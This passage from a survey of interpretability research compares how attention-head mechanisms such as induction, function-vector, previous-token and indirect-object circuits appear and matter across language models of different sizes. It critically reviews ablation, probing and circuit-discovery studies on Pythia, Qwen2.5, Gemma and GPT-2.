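Strong 1-back attention appeared at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, at every size. A single smooth curve fitted to all 36 models, with training step as its only input, explained 95% of the variance. The average correlation between trajectories was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for two models of different sizes, so trajectories varied slightly more between sizes than between seeds. In larger models, 1-back attention began earlier, rose more steeply and peaked higher.

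Every trajectory starts low and ends high, so even fairly different ones would correlate strongly. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, when much of the rise takes place, so small differences in onset are hard to measure. The higher peak may partly reflect the number of heads, because Trott took the maximum over all heads, and the 410M model has 384 while the 14M model has 24. The maximum of 384 heads will tend to exceed the maximum of 24 even if the heads themselves are no more specialised.

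The heads' position was less consistent than their timing. In the 14M models, the strongest 1-back heads formed in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, and across sizes there was only some evidence of a peak in the middle layers. The positional results also changed when Trott divided a head's attention to the previous token by its attention to the current one, but the timing results held up.

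Trott shows that an attention pattern appears at a predictable time in models of four sizes, though the largest is small, at 410 million parameters. Trott didn't ablate any heads, and notes that the study didn't investigate their role in the models' predictions.

### Resemblance by inheritance

Newer families are more capable than Pythia and cover a wider range of tasks, but many of their small models descend from larger ones. Developers have two common ways to do this. In pruning, they delete parts of a large model and continue training what is left. In distillation, they train a small "student" to match the output of a larger "teacher". *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on an earlier generation of its open models, gives the quantity the student minimises:

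$$-\sum_x P_T(x \mid x_c)\, \log P_S(x \mid x_c)$$

$P_T$ and $P_S$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to a next token $x$ after the context $x_c$. The student has to reproduce the teacher's whole distribution, including the probabilities it gives to wrong answers, whereas ordinary training rewards only the token that came next.

Meta made the 1B and 3B text models in *Llama 3.2* (2024) by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, then training the pruned models with the outputs of the 8B and 70B models as targets. A head in the 1B model could therefore be what remains of a particular head in the 8B model. Finding the same circuit in both would show that it survived pruning, but not that training had produced it twice.

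Distillation ties models together more loosely than shared weights do, because the student copies the teacher's outputs and might compute them differently. The choice of teacher still affects the student. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes experiments in which 3B and 14B models learned from versions of Mistral Small 3.1. A teacher that had already been through instruction training produced a 3B student that was better at science and mathematics but about the same on general knowledge. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the Gemma 3 models, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, were also trained with distillation. If several sizes had the same teacher, a mechanism they share might come from that teacher.

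How much it matters that one model was pruned or distilled from another depends on the claim. Someone testing whether a circuit found in Llama 3.2 1B also operates in Llama 3.1 8B can ignore this shared ancestry, or even welcome it, because it makes a match more likely. Showing that models of any size tend to learn the circuit requires models that were trained independently. Only this second claim would extend to a new, larger model unrelated to either. Model cards and technical reports usually disclose pruning and distillation, and researchers should check them for each size they use, since a developer may prune or distill only the smaller models.

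Models within a family can also differ in design. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Wieting et al., 2026) presents models from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters, some dense and some mixture-of-experts. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks, so its parameter count overstates the computation used per token. Comparing it with a dense model from the same family changes both size and design.

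### Suites with trained autoencoders

For work on features, Gemma 3's existing sparse autoencoders may outweigh the drawbacks of its origins, because training them on every layer of a large model takes a lot of compute. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides them for every layer of the 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B models, trained on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. It also includes transcoders, which approximate an MLP's computation using sparse features. Google DeepMind (2025) released the collection in December 2025.

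Several choices make it easier to compare models of different sizes. In each model, McDougall and colleagues trained a wider range of autoencoders at four layers, at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the depth. The halfway layer is number 9 in the 270M model and number 31 in the 27B model. The dictionary sizes are the same for all five models, with 16,000 or 256,000 features at every layer and up to a million at the four selected layers. But larger models have a wider residual stream, so the same dictionary size gives them fewer features per dimension. A feature that seems to be missing from the 27B model might only be missing from its dictionary.

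At those four layers, the release also includes autoencoders trained from different seeds, for one combination of dictionary size and sparsity. Comparing them shows how much the features vary when only the autoencoder's seed changes. Estimating a noise floor for the models themselves would require Gemma 3 models trained from other seeds.

### Pythia against Qwen2.5

A comparison between families shows what can go wrong without these controls. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Sohan Venkatesh compared three Pythia models with three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which, unlike Pythia, uses grouped-query attention. For each task, Venkatesh ablated heads in order, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to remove 80% of performance. The factual recall test used either the facts that each model could recall or only those that all three models in its family could recall.

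| Model | Indirect object | Induction | Facts known to the model | Facts shared by the family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The Qwen2.5 counts are lower in every column and at every size, which Venkatesh attributes to attention type rather than model size. But the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, as Venkatesh acknowledges, and any of these could contribute. The prompts could also contribute, because on factual recall Pythia was given sentences to complete and Qwen2.5 was given questions to answer.

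The unit of counting also differs. Ablating a shared value head in Qwen2.5 disables every head that depends on it, which is six heads in the 1.5B model and seven in the other two. On the indirect object task, the five highest-scoring heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B are neighbours in layer 0 that share one value head. Ablating it disables six heads, whereas Pythia-1.4B broke after losing two. Counted by heads disabled, Pythia's circuit is more concentrated. The gap on shared facts, 50 against one, is too large to be explained by this difference in counting.

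In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical heads for both names and facts are in layer 0, the first layer, and removing all attention there cut factual accuracy by 97% and 93%. Every later layer builds on the output of layer 0, so damage there might impair the model's handling of text in general. As a control, Venkatesh ablated heads in other layers, which did no harm. This rules out the possibility that any ablation would break the model, but not that ablating layer 0 causes general damage. A better control would be to measure how well the model predicts ordinary text after the same ablation. One result counts against general damage. On the indirect object task, the ablated Qwen2.5-1.5B preferred the wrong name by about 1 logit, whereas a model with only general damage should have no strong preference. The 7B model's logit difference ended up close to zero, as general damage would predict.

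The evidence that size doesn't matter is also mixed. On the facts that each Pythia model could recall, the count fell from 135 to 36 to 4 as size increased. On shared facts, it went from 135 to 50 to 93, with no clear trend. The larger models recall more facts, and probably harder ones, so the first comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of difficulty. Pythia-160M's induction result is uninformative because the model already did worse than chance on the task.

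Venkatesh's paper gives conflicting ablation counts for factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, with one in its table and eight at one point in its text. It describes a sudden transition between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, after which factual recall depends on a single bottleneck. The circuit becomes more concentrated with size if the correct count is eight. If it is one, the 0.5B model already had the bottleneck, which only moved from layer 4 to layer 0.

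Venkatesh suggests training matched models with and without grouped-query attention, which would settle the architectural question. A first step that takes less compute would be to ablate Pythia's heads in groups of six or seven and give both model families the same prompts.

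## Component signatures and their causal role at different sizes

Trott studied previous-token heads only through their attention. For induction heads, researchers have both scored the attention pattern and ablated the heads across a wide range of model sizes. The pattern is about as strong in large models as in small ones, but the heads seem to matter less for some of the abilities researchers first credited to them.

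### From two layers to 13 billion parameters

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. In-context learning is a model's use of earlier text in its input to make better predictions, without any change to its weights. They measured it by comparing the loss at two positions. The loss $L_t$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct token at position $t$, averaged over many texts. Later papers usually write the comparison as

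$$\text{token-loss difference} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

so that a higher value means the model gains more from the extra context.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. In standard models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly early in training, and over the same period the token-loss difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The final difference was nearly the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters.

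The evidence that induction heads caused this improvement was weaker for larger models, as their own ratings show:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

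In small models without MLP layers, ablations showed that almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. In models with MLPs, some in-context learning may come from interactions between the MLPs and the heads, which makes ablations harder to interpret. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, which ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, so they relied on timing and a few examples. In the largest model, for instance, one head that copied repeated random tokens also matched words across English, French and German.

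"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" argues from continuity that the simplest explanation for similar measurements at every model size is that large models use the same mechanism as small ones. The paper also notes that this inference could fail because larger models have more heads. Other kinds of head could form alongside induction heads and, above some size, contribute more than induction heads do.

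### Induction heads and function-vector heads

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ablated attention heads in 12 models: seven Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four GPT-2 models and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which matter when a prompt contains several worked examples of a task, such as countries paired with their capitals. Function-vector heads output a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. Adding this vector to a model's activations can make the model perform the task without useful examples.

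To score induction, Yin and Steinhardt gave each model 50 random tokens $r_1, \dots, r_{50}$ followed by the same tokens again, $r'_1, \dots, r'_{50}$. If $A_h(x, y)$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from token $x$ to token $y$, the score is

$$S_I(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{50} A_h(r'_i, r_{i+1})$$

The prefix-matching score is averaged over 1,000 random sequences and divided by the total attention, which gives a value between 0 and 1. It does not measure copying.

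The function-vector score starts from a prompt $\tilde p$ in which the researchers have shuffled the answers, so that the examples no longer show the task. They replace one head's output with $\bar h_t$, its average output on intact prompts for task $t$, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rises:

$$S_{FV}(h) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\ h := \bar h_t) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

If the probability of "Cairo" is 5% on a shuffled prompt and 8% after the replacement, the head scores 0.03 on that prompt. The final score is an average over many prompts and tasks.

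The induction score is a signature because it uses only attention. The function-vector score already involves an intervention, so a head that scores highly has passed one causal test. Yin and Steinhardt then compared the two groups of heads by ablating them on the same kind of task, which gives function-vector heads an advantage. They scored heads on 26 tasks and evaluated the ablations on 19 others, which guards against overfitting to particular tasks but does not remove this advantage.

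In each model, Yin and Steinhardt treated the top 2% of heads by induction score as induction heads and the top 2% by function-vector score as function-vector heads. For each kind, that is one head out of 48 in Pythia-70M and about 20 out of 1,024 in Pythia-6.9B. Because the cutoff is by rank, every model will seem to have both kinds. Pythia-70M's function-vector scores were very low, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the model may be too small to have function-vector heads.

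Seven models had no overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads, and the other five had 5% to 15%. But induction and function-vector scores were correlated, and in most models the function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Ablating the heads with the highest induction scores can therefore also remove function-vector heads, especially if the ablation covers a tenth or a fifth of the model's heads.

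### Ablation with exclusion

Yin and Steinhardt mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads, replacing each head's output with its average over the task prompts. They then measured few-shot accuracy, the share of correct answers on prompts with ten worked examples. When they removed heads strictly in order of score, ablating function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than ablating induction heads, which lowered it more than ablating random heads.

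They then repeated the experiment, excluding heads that ranked high on both scores. To test induction heads, they ablated the heads with the highest induction scores but skipped any in the top 2% for function vectors. They tested function-vector heads the same way, skipping the top 2% for induction. For example, the heads with the highest induction scores might be a, b, c and d, with b also in the top 2% for function vectors. Ablating three induction heads would then mean ablating a, c and d.

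In models above 1 billion parameters, ablating induction heads this way reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads still caused a large drop, and the gap between the two effects widened with size. In Pythia-70M, ablating either kind of head had a similar effect. Induction scores were similar at every size, so a researcher who measured only the signature would have missed the change.

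Exclusion measures only what each group contributes on its own and leaves out any contribution they share. Most of the function-vector heads left in place also have fairly high induction scores, so they may perform enough induction to make up for the removed heads, much as backup heads do for the name movers in GPT-2 small. The experiment therefore shows that large models can perform these tasks without the heads that do only induction, but not that they can perform them without induction.

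The trend with size is less certain than the result for large models. Each size has only one training run, and the top 2% of heads in the smallest model is a single head. Accuracy that starts low can't fall far, so the gap in percentage points could widen with size even if the proportional effects stayed the same.

Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads in Pythia began as induction heads, with high induction scores that declined as training continued. No head changed in the opposite direction. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. They conjecture that learning induction helps a model learn function vectors.

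### Few-shot accuracy and token-loss difference

The ranking reverses when the outcome is token-loss difference. In models above 345 million parameters, Yin and Steinhardt found that ablating induction heads with exclusion lowered this difference more than ablating function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, neither ablation had much more effect than ablating random heads.

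An ablation that raises the loss equally at both positions doesn't change the token-loss difference, $L_{50} - L_{500}$. Suppose $L_{50}$ is 3.2 and $L_{500}$ is 2.8. One ablation raises both by 0.3, and another raises $L_{50}$ by 0.05 and $L_{500}$ by 0.2. The difference stays at 0.4 after the first ablation and falls to 0.25 after the second, even though the first raises the loss more at both positions.

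Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found this pattern in a standard 3-billion-parameter model. They got the same split between the two measures when they repeated the ablations with exclusion. When they ablated 9% of the heads, the damage from ablating function-vector heads levelled off after the early tokens, while the damage from ablating induction heads kept growing with token position. Ablating function-vector heads still hurt late-token prediction more, but ablating induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more.

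The other part of the explanation is that ordinary text repeats itself. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) found that 31.7% of the tokens in their training data completed a two-token sequence that had already appeared in the context, so a model could predict them by copying. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on Pythia's recipe but left those tokens out of the loss, which removed much of the training signal for copying. At step 5,000, this model continued repeated random sequences with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for a model trained normally. A control model trained with the same number of randomly chosen tokens left out of the loss scored 93.5%.

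The model that copied poorly did about as well as the normal one on 34 few-shot tasks designed to require more than copying, averaging 19.5% accuracy against 20.6%. In some of these tasks, the correct answer often appears among the examples. When Şahin and colleagues removed such examples, the model that copied poorly did better than the normal one, at 22.1% against 15.1%. Its token-loss difference nevertheless got worse during training, while the normal model's improved sharply. The two models' token-loss differences were statistically indistinguishable on tokens that copying could not predict, so on ordinary text the measure mostly reflects copying.

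These results also count against the conjecture that function vectors depend on induction. The model that copied poorly had fewer and weaker induction heads, but it still developed function-vector heads, and its few-shot ability appeared at about the same time. Some induction remained, however, so a small amount could still be necessary.

Induction heads remain important in larger models for tasks that require copying. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on synthetic token sequences that a model can learn to predict only from context. Ablating all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but did much worse than before. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect.

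Models of the same size can depend on induction heads to different degrees. Kapl and colleagues compared their standard 36-layer model with one they grew from four layers to 36 by repeatedly duplicating layers during training. Both models saw the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. When the researchers ablated larger fractions of the heads, removing induction heads hurt the grown model more than the standard one on both measures. Ten of the grown model's twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers. In both models, function-vector heads still mattered more than induction heads for few-shot accuracy.

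### Strengthening the signature during training

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested whether strengthening a mechanism's signature improves the associated behaviour, as it should if a strong signature meant an important mechanism. They used models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, training some on natural text alone and others on natural text mixed with short snippets in which a sequence of 20 random tokens appeared twice. The chance of inserting a snippet before each natural example started at 50% and fell steadily to zero by the end of training. All models of a given size had the same training compute. Other versions used snippets with the second copy reversed, or a mixture of both kinds.

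Sabry and Belz then measured few-shot accuracy on 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing the first item in a list. They zeroed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, with a minimum of one, and compared this with zeroing the same number of random heads. The changes in the table are relative to each model's accuracy before ablation.

| Size | Training text | Accuracy | Change without induction heads | Change without random heads |
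|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | Natural only | 5.3% | −22.6% | +17.0% |
| 0.13B | With copied snippets | 4.1% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5B | Natural only | 9.6% | −14.6% | −4.2% |
| 0.5B | With copied snippets | 7.8% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1B | Natural only | 20.0% | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| 1B | With copied snippets | 15.2% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

At the two smaller sizes, snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers and slightly increased their number, but did not reliably improve accuracy. At every size, ablating induction heads caused the largest proportional drop in the model trained on natural text alone. Sabry and Belz conclude that training can make a mechanism more visible without making the model depend on it. The training text made little difference on 14 standard benchmarks.

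The paper's data support this less firmly than it suggests. At 1 billion parameters, training with copied snippets did not strengthen the signature. The model trained on natural text had 12 heads with a positive induction score, compared with six in the model trained with the snippets. The natural-text model was also more accurate and depended more on its induction heads, so a stronger signature accompanied a larger causal role at that size.

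Comparing each model with its own random-ablation control also reverses the order of the two models at 0.5 billion parameters. The model trained with copied snippets lost 14.1 points more than its control, and the model trained on natural text lost 10.4 more. The results at 0.13 billion are mostly noise, because a 22.6% drop from an accuracy of 5.3% is only 1.2 percentage points, and removing random heads seemed to improve accuracy by 0.9.

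Sabry and Belz's result does not directly conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's. Sabry and Belz did not exclude function-vector heads, so their ablation corresponds to Yin and Steinhardt's first experiment, in which removing induction heads also did more damage than removing random ones. Some of that damage may come from heads that are both induction and function-vector heads. In ten of the 19 tasks, the answer is one of the words in the question, which favours copying. Sabry and Belz also removed at least one head per layer, which amounted to about 8% of all heads in the smallest model but only 4% in the largest.

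Training length may also explain the difference. The largest models in this study trained on about 20 billion tokens, while function-vector heads appeared in Pythia after about 34 billion. Some of these models may have stopped training before such heads had fully formed. But they used much smaller batches, and so had more updates than Pythia did, and it's unclear whether the number of tokens or the number of updates determines when the heads form.

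### Features that a probe can read but the model may not use

A simple classifier, called a probe, can read a feature from a model even when that feature has little effect on the output, as with parts of speech in BERT. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested probes and interventions together in six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints each. The tasks were artificial contrasts between answers, some with distracting cues added.

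On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored at least 0.99 in every model from step 1,000 on. The same information took much longer to appear in the models' answers. On the same scale, the 12-billion-parameter model's answer scores rose from 0.52 to 0.91, passing 0.9 only at the final checkpoint.

To test whether the models used the information the probe detected, Xun added the probe's direction to the activations and measured the change in the correct answer's logit relative to its strongest competitor. As a control, Xun added random directions of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the probe's direction had no more effect than the random ones. Four of the five exceptions came in the first 2,000 steps and made the correct answer less likely. The only significant improvement, in the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000, had disappeared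 by step 16,000. About two of the 48 tests would cross the significance threshold by chance.

The paper's subtitle describes representations that become readable before they become causal, but the experiments mostly showed no later causal effect. This does not prove that the models ignore the information. A direction that separates two classes well for a probe may not be the one that later layers use. Xun's noise floor also rose with size, reaching 0.029 at 6.9 billion parameters and 0.033 at 12 billion. The largest effect at any size was 0.016, which would have been undetectable in the two largest models.

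The strength of the intervention is also hard to compare across checkpoints. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the typical activation along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training, so adding a vector of length 1 shifts the activation by 26 times the typical value at the start and by less than half of it at the end. Xun tried several strengths, and none had an effect in the combinations without a significant result, which partly answers this concern. Repeating the experiment in two sizes of OLMo 2 gave results in the same direction, which Xun considers weak evidence.

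The early probe scores also need to be compared with scores from an untrained model, whose activations already contain the words of the prompt. The study's first checkpoint was at step 1,000, so it doesn't show how much of the information a probe could have read before training. Xun checked the weight files and found that a public copy of Pythia-2.8B had identical weights under different checkpoint labels. Other studies that compare Pythia checkpoints should run the same check.

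Information can also become readable at one depth in a model and causally active at another. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studied how models infer a user's expertise. A probe could read the inferred expertise in early layers, but it influenced the output only in later ones. A study that intervenes at the layer where a probe works best could therefore miss the effect in one model and find it in another, merely because the layer where the information is most readable is further from the layer where it affects the output in the first model.

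### Controls for ablations at several sizes

Random ablations should match the targeted ones in number and also in layer, because of the problem with layer 0 in Qwen2.5. They also need enough repetitions, since the number of repetitions limits how low the p-value can be. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports high induction scores, from 0.87 to 0.98, in eight small models, and compares ablating the top induction head with ablating each of 24 random heads. The effect was 9.6 standard deviations above the random average in OPT-125M and 2.1 in Pythia-410M, but both had a p-value of 0.04, the lowest possible with 24 random heads (1/25). In the GPT-2 models, the effect was weak or not significant despite the high induction scores.

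That study also ablated the MLP in the same layer as the induction head. In Pythia-70M, this lowered a copying score by 2.16, while ablating the head lowered it by 1.41. A test that compares heads only with other heads would not reveal the MLP's larger effect.

Since accuracy differs between sizes, it helps to express the damage as a share of what each model had to lose:

$$E = \frac{m_{\text{random}} - m_{\text{targeted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{chance}}}$$

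If a model scores 50% normally, 46% after random ablations and 30% after targeted ones, and chance is 10%, then $E$ is (46 − 30)/(50 − 10), or 0.4. When a model scores close to chance before ablation, the denominator is too small for $E$ to mean much, and it is better to report that the task can't test the mechanism at that size.

To separate the effects of correlated components, a researcher can ablate induction heads alone, function-vector heads alone, and then both together. If ablating both does much more damage than the sum of the separate effects, the two groups can probably substitute for each other. Exclusion alone would not reveal this. It also helps to select heads by a fixed score threshold as well as by rank, so that the researcher can find that a small model has no function-vector heads.

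The study should test a copying task and few-shot tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt. If it uses token-loss difference, it should also report $L_{50}$ and $L_{500}$ separately. A large model might depend on induction heads as much as a small one for copying but hardly at all for translation, in which case the study would have to state which task its claim about transfer covers.

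## Finding the same circuit again at each size

Ablating one kind of head measures what those heads contribute, but a mechanism also includes the connections between its parts. To test a whole mechanism, researchers can search for its circuit separately in each model and compare the results. Tigges and colleagues did this in the Pythia suite. For one task, they also tested whether models of five sizes carried out each step of the circuit's algorithm.

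### Four tasks and an automatic search

They chose tasks that small models can learn and that earlier studies had already analysed in other models.

| Task | Prompt | Expected answer | Change in the corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary", not "John" | Mary gives the drink |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he", not "she" | A name of the other gender |
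| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Any number above 32 | The first year ends in 01 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are", not "is" | "The key" replaces "The keys" |

Patching one edge at a time would take too long, since even Pythia-410M has about 80,000 edges. Tigges and colleagues used a faster method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which estimates the effect of every edge from a fixed number of passes through the model. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimate is

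$$s(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}\right|_{\text{point } k}$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, $x_v$ is the input to $v$, and $L$ is the loss. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with $v$'s input, so multiplying it by the change in $u$'s output approximates the effect of corrupting the edge from $u$ to $v$. A single gradient can be misleading where the loss is flat, so the method averages gradients at $m$ points between the corrupted and clean inputs.

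Tigges and colleagues ranked the edges by the size of their scores. They then searched for the smallest set of edges, up to 5% of the model's total, that kept at least 80% of the model's performance while all other edges carried corrupted activations. They ran this search at each checkpoint of the models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For the 6.9 and 12 billion parameter models, they measured only behaviour, not circuits.

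All the models except the smallest performed about equally well on these tasks by the end of training, so differences between their circuits are less likely to come from differences in ability. Larger models didn't always learn faster. On the indirect object task, models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, and the two largest learned at about the same pace as Pythia-160M.

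### Testing each step of the indirect object algorithm

A list of edges that passes the 80% threshold doesn't show what the edges do. For the indirect object task, Tigges and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that isolates the effect of one component on another:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt and on an altered one, and save the activations from both.
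2. Rerun the clean prompt with one head, the sender, set to its altered value. Hold the other heads at their clean values and record what the receivers, a chosen set of later components, would now compute.
3. Run the clean prompt again with only the receivers changed to those recorded values, and measure the change in the logit difference.

If $e_h$ is this change for sender $h$, and $T$ is the set of heads that pass a test for the expected function, the share of the step that known types of head explain is

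$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{h \in T} |e_h|}{\sum_{\text{all } h} |e_h|}$$

Suppose the effects of all earlier heads on the name movers add up to 2.0 in absolute value, and the effects of the heads that pass the S-inhibition test add up to 1.2. S-inhibition heads then explain 60% of that step. The study calculated one such share for each of the algorithm's three steps.

| Step | Receivers | Heads that count | Test for the function |
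|---|---|---|---|
| Write the answer | Output logits | Name mover and copy-suppression heads | Score above 10% for copying or for suppressing copies |
| Steer attention | Name mover heads | S-inhibition heads | Removing their positional signal lowers the logit difference and moves the name movers' attention from the right name to the repeated one |
| Detect the repeated name | S-inhibition heads | Induction and duplicate-token heads | Above-average score for either attention pattern |

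The researchers compute the copying score from a head's weights. They take the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, multiply it by the head's value and output matrices, and convert the result to logits. The score is the share of names whose own token is among the five highest logits. For copy suppression, they keep only the part of a head's effect that lowers the logits of tokens that the head attends to and the model already predicts. The score is the share of the head's usual effect that remains.

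Across the five sizes from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. They stayed fairly level from when the circuit formed to the end of training. Pythia-70M never learned the task, so it has no algorithm to compare.

This is much stronger evidence than a matching attention pattern, because it comes from interventions and follows the connections between heads. But a share of 50% means that heads fitting none of the expected types could account for up to half of a step. Some tests are also lenient, especially the one for detecting the repeated name, where a head only has to score above average. Tigges and colleagues didn't compare the shares with those of randomly chosen heads, and they had only one training run per size. The many checkpoints show that the algorithm is stable within each run, but they aren't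 independent models. The other three tasks had no comparable step-by-step test, so the evidence that algorithms carry over across sizes comes mainly from this one task.

### Where the circuits differ

Tigges and colleagues found no duplicate-token heads in Pythia-160M's circuit, although the larger models had them. Induction heads also respond to a repeated name, and in this circuit they alone pass that information to the S-inhibition heads. Pythia-160M therefore seems to carry out the same step with fewer types of head.

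Individual heads also changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which raises the logit of the next item in a series (such as "Friday" after "Thursday"), faded late in training while a head in the last layer took over more of its role. Performance hardly changed in either case. Since roles can move between heads in one model without changing its algorithm, finding them in different heads of a larger model is weak evidence that the mechanism is different.

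Copy-suppression heads are a more serious exception. In Pythia they lower the logit of the wrong name, which helps performance, but the corresponding heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the right name, which hurts it. Using the ablation effect in GPT-2 small to predict the effect in Pythia would therefore give the wrong sign.

This difference appears within GPT-2 as well as between model families. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the original path-patching analysis in GPT-2 Medium, which has about three times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. They found all the types of head that Wang and colleagues had described. But in the larger model, one head that lowers the logit of whatever name it attends to attended to the repeated name, and it contributed more to the right answer than any other head. The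 heads that influenced it were mostly different from those that influenced the name movers. Tigges and colleagues similarly found that the name movers in Pythia-160M use the S-inhibition signal but the copy-suppression heads do not.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have the capacity to control the two types of head separately. Size can't fully explain the difference, because Pythia-160M has as many layers and heads as GPT-2 small and already has the helpful version. Training data, training length or the random seed could each contribute.

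### Circuit size and model size

Tigges and colleagues also report that larger models have larger circuits. They averaged the number of nodes in each circuit over all checkpoints and correlated it with model size. The correlation was 0.72 for indirect objects and for subject-verb agreement, 0.9 for greater-than and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. They don't state how many models each correlation includes, but it is apparently six, the number of Pythia sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

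Six points leave a lot of uncertainty. The usual method is to convert $r$ to $z = \operatorname{artanh}(r)$, which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. For $r = 0.72$ and $n = 6$,

$$z = 0.91 \pm 1.96 \times 0.58$$

This gives a range for $z$ from −0.22 to 2.04, which converts back to a 95% confidence interval for $r$ from −0.22 to 0.97. The same calculation gives −0.41 to 0.95 for gendered pronouns and 0.33 to 0.99 for greater-than. Only the greater-than interval excludes zero, and the approximation is rough with so few points.

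Even a reliable correlation wouldn't show that larger models need more heads because they have more parameters. Larger models usually have more heads in total, so a circuit that always took up the same fraction of the model would also grow. Pythia-1B helps to separate the effects of parameter count and head count because it has more than twice as many parameters as Pythia-410M but fewer heads. The circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found for a copying task kept about 3,500 of the 410M model's 80,581 edges (4.4%) and about 900 of the 1B model's 10,009 (9.1%). Some of this drop in circuit size may come from a looser search threshold at 1B, since moving the threshold by one step changed circuit size by a factor of two or three.

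### Replications on other tasks

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", where the model should prefer C to B. In GPT-2 Medium, early heads favour B because they repeat the first premise. Induction heads detect that B occurs twice, a later head suppresses B, and mover heads carry C to the final position. Ablations showed that, when the terms were letters, this circuit was necessary and sufficient for the task.

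They then compared the patching patterns in other models. The larger GPT-2 models showed similar suppression, although the contributions of individual heads became more complex. Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M gave erratic results, while Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and Llama 3.2 1B resembled GPT-2 Medium. The two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, also suppressed B, but at the last token instead of at the position of C.

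The erratic models were also the ones that couldn't do the task, with accuracies of 19% and 0%, so we can learn little about scale from their results. Pythia-1B is harder to interpret because its patching pattern counted as compatible even though it preferred the right letter in only 30% of cases. A similar flow of information evidently doesn't guarantee the behaviour the circuit is supposed to explain.

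Research on syntax has tested larger models. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) examined filler-gap dependencies, in which a word such as "what" stands in for something missing later in the sentence. Each Pythia size handled several such constructions with one shared, localised mechanism, and models with more layers did so earlier in the network. The pattern was similar in the models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, which have the same number of layers and heads but different widths. Gemma 3 models with 1 and 12 billion parameters showed comparable trends. Depth seems to affect where the mechanism sits, while width seems to have little effect.

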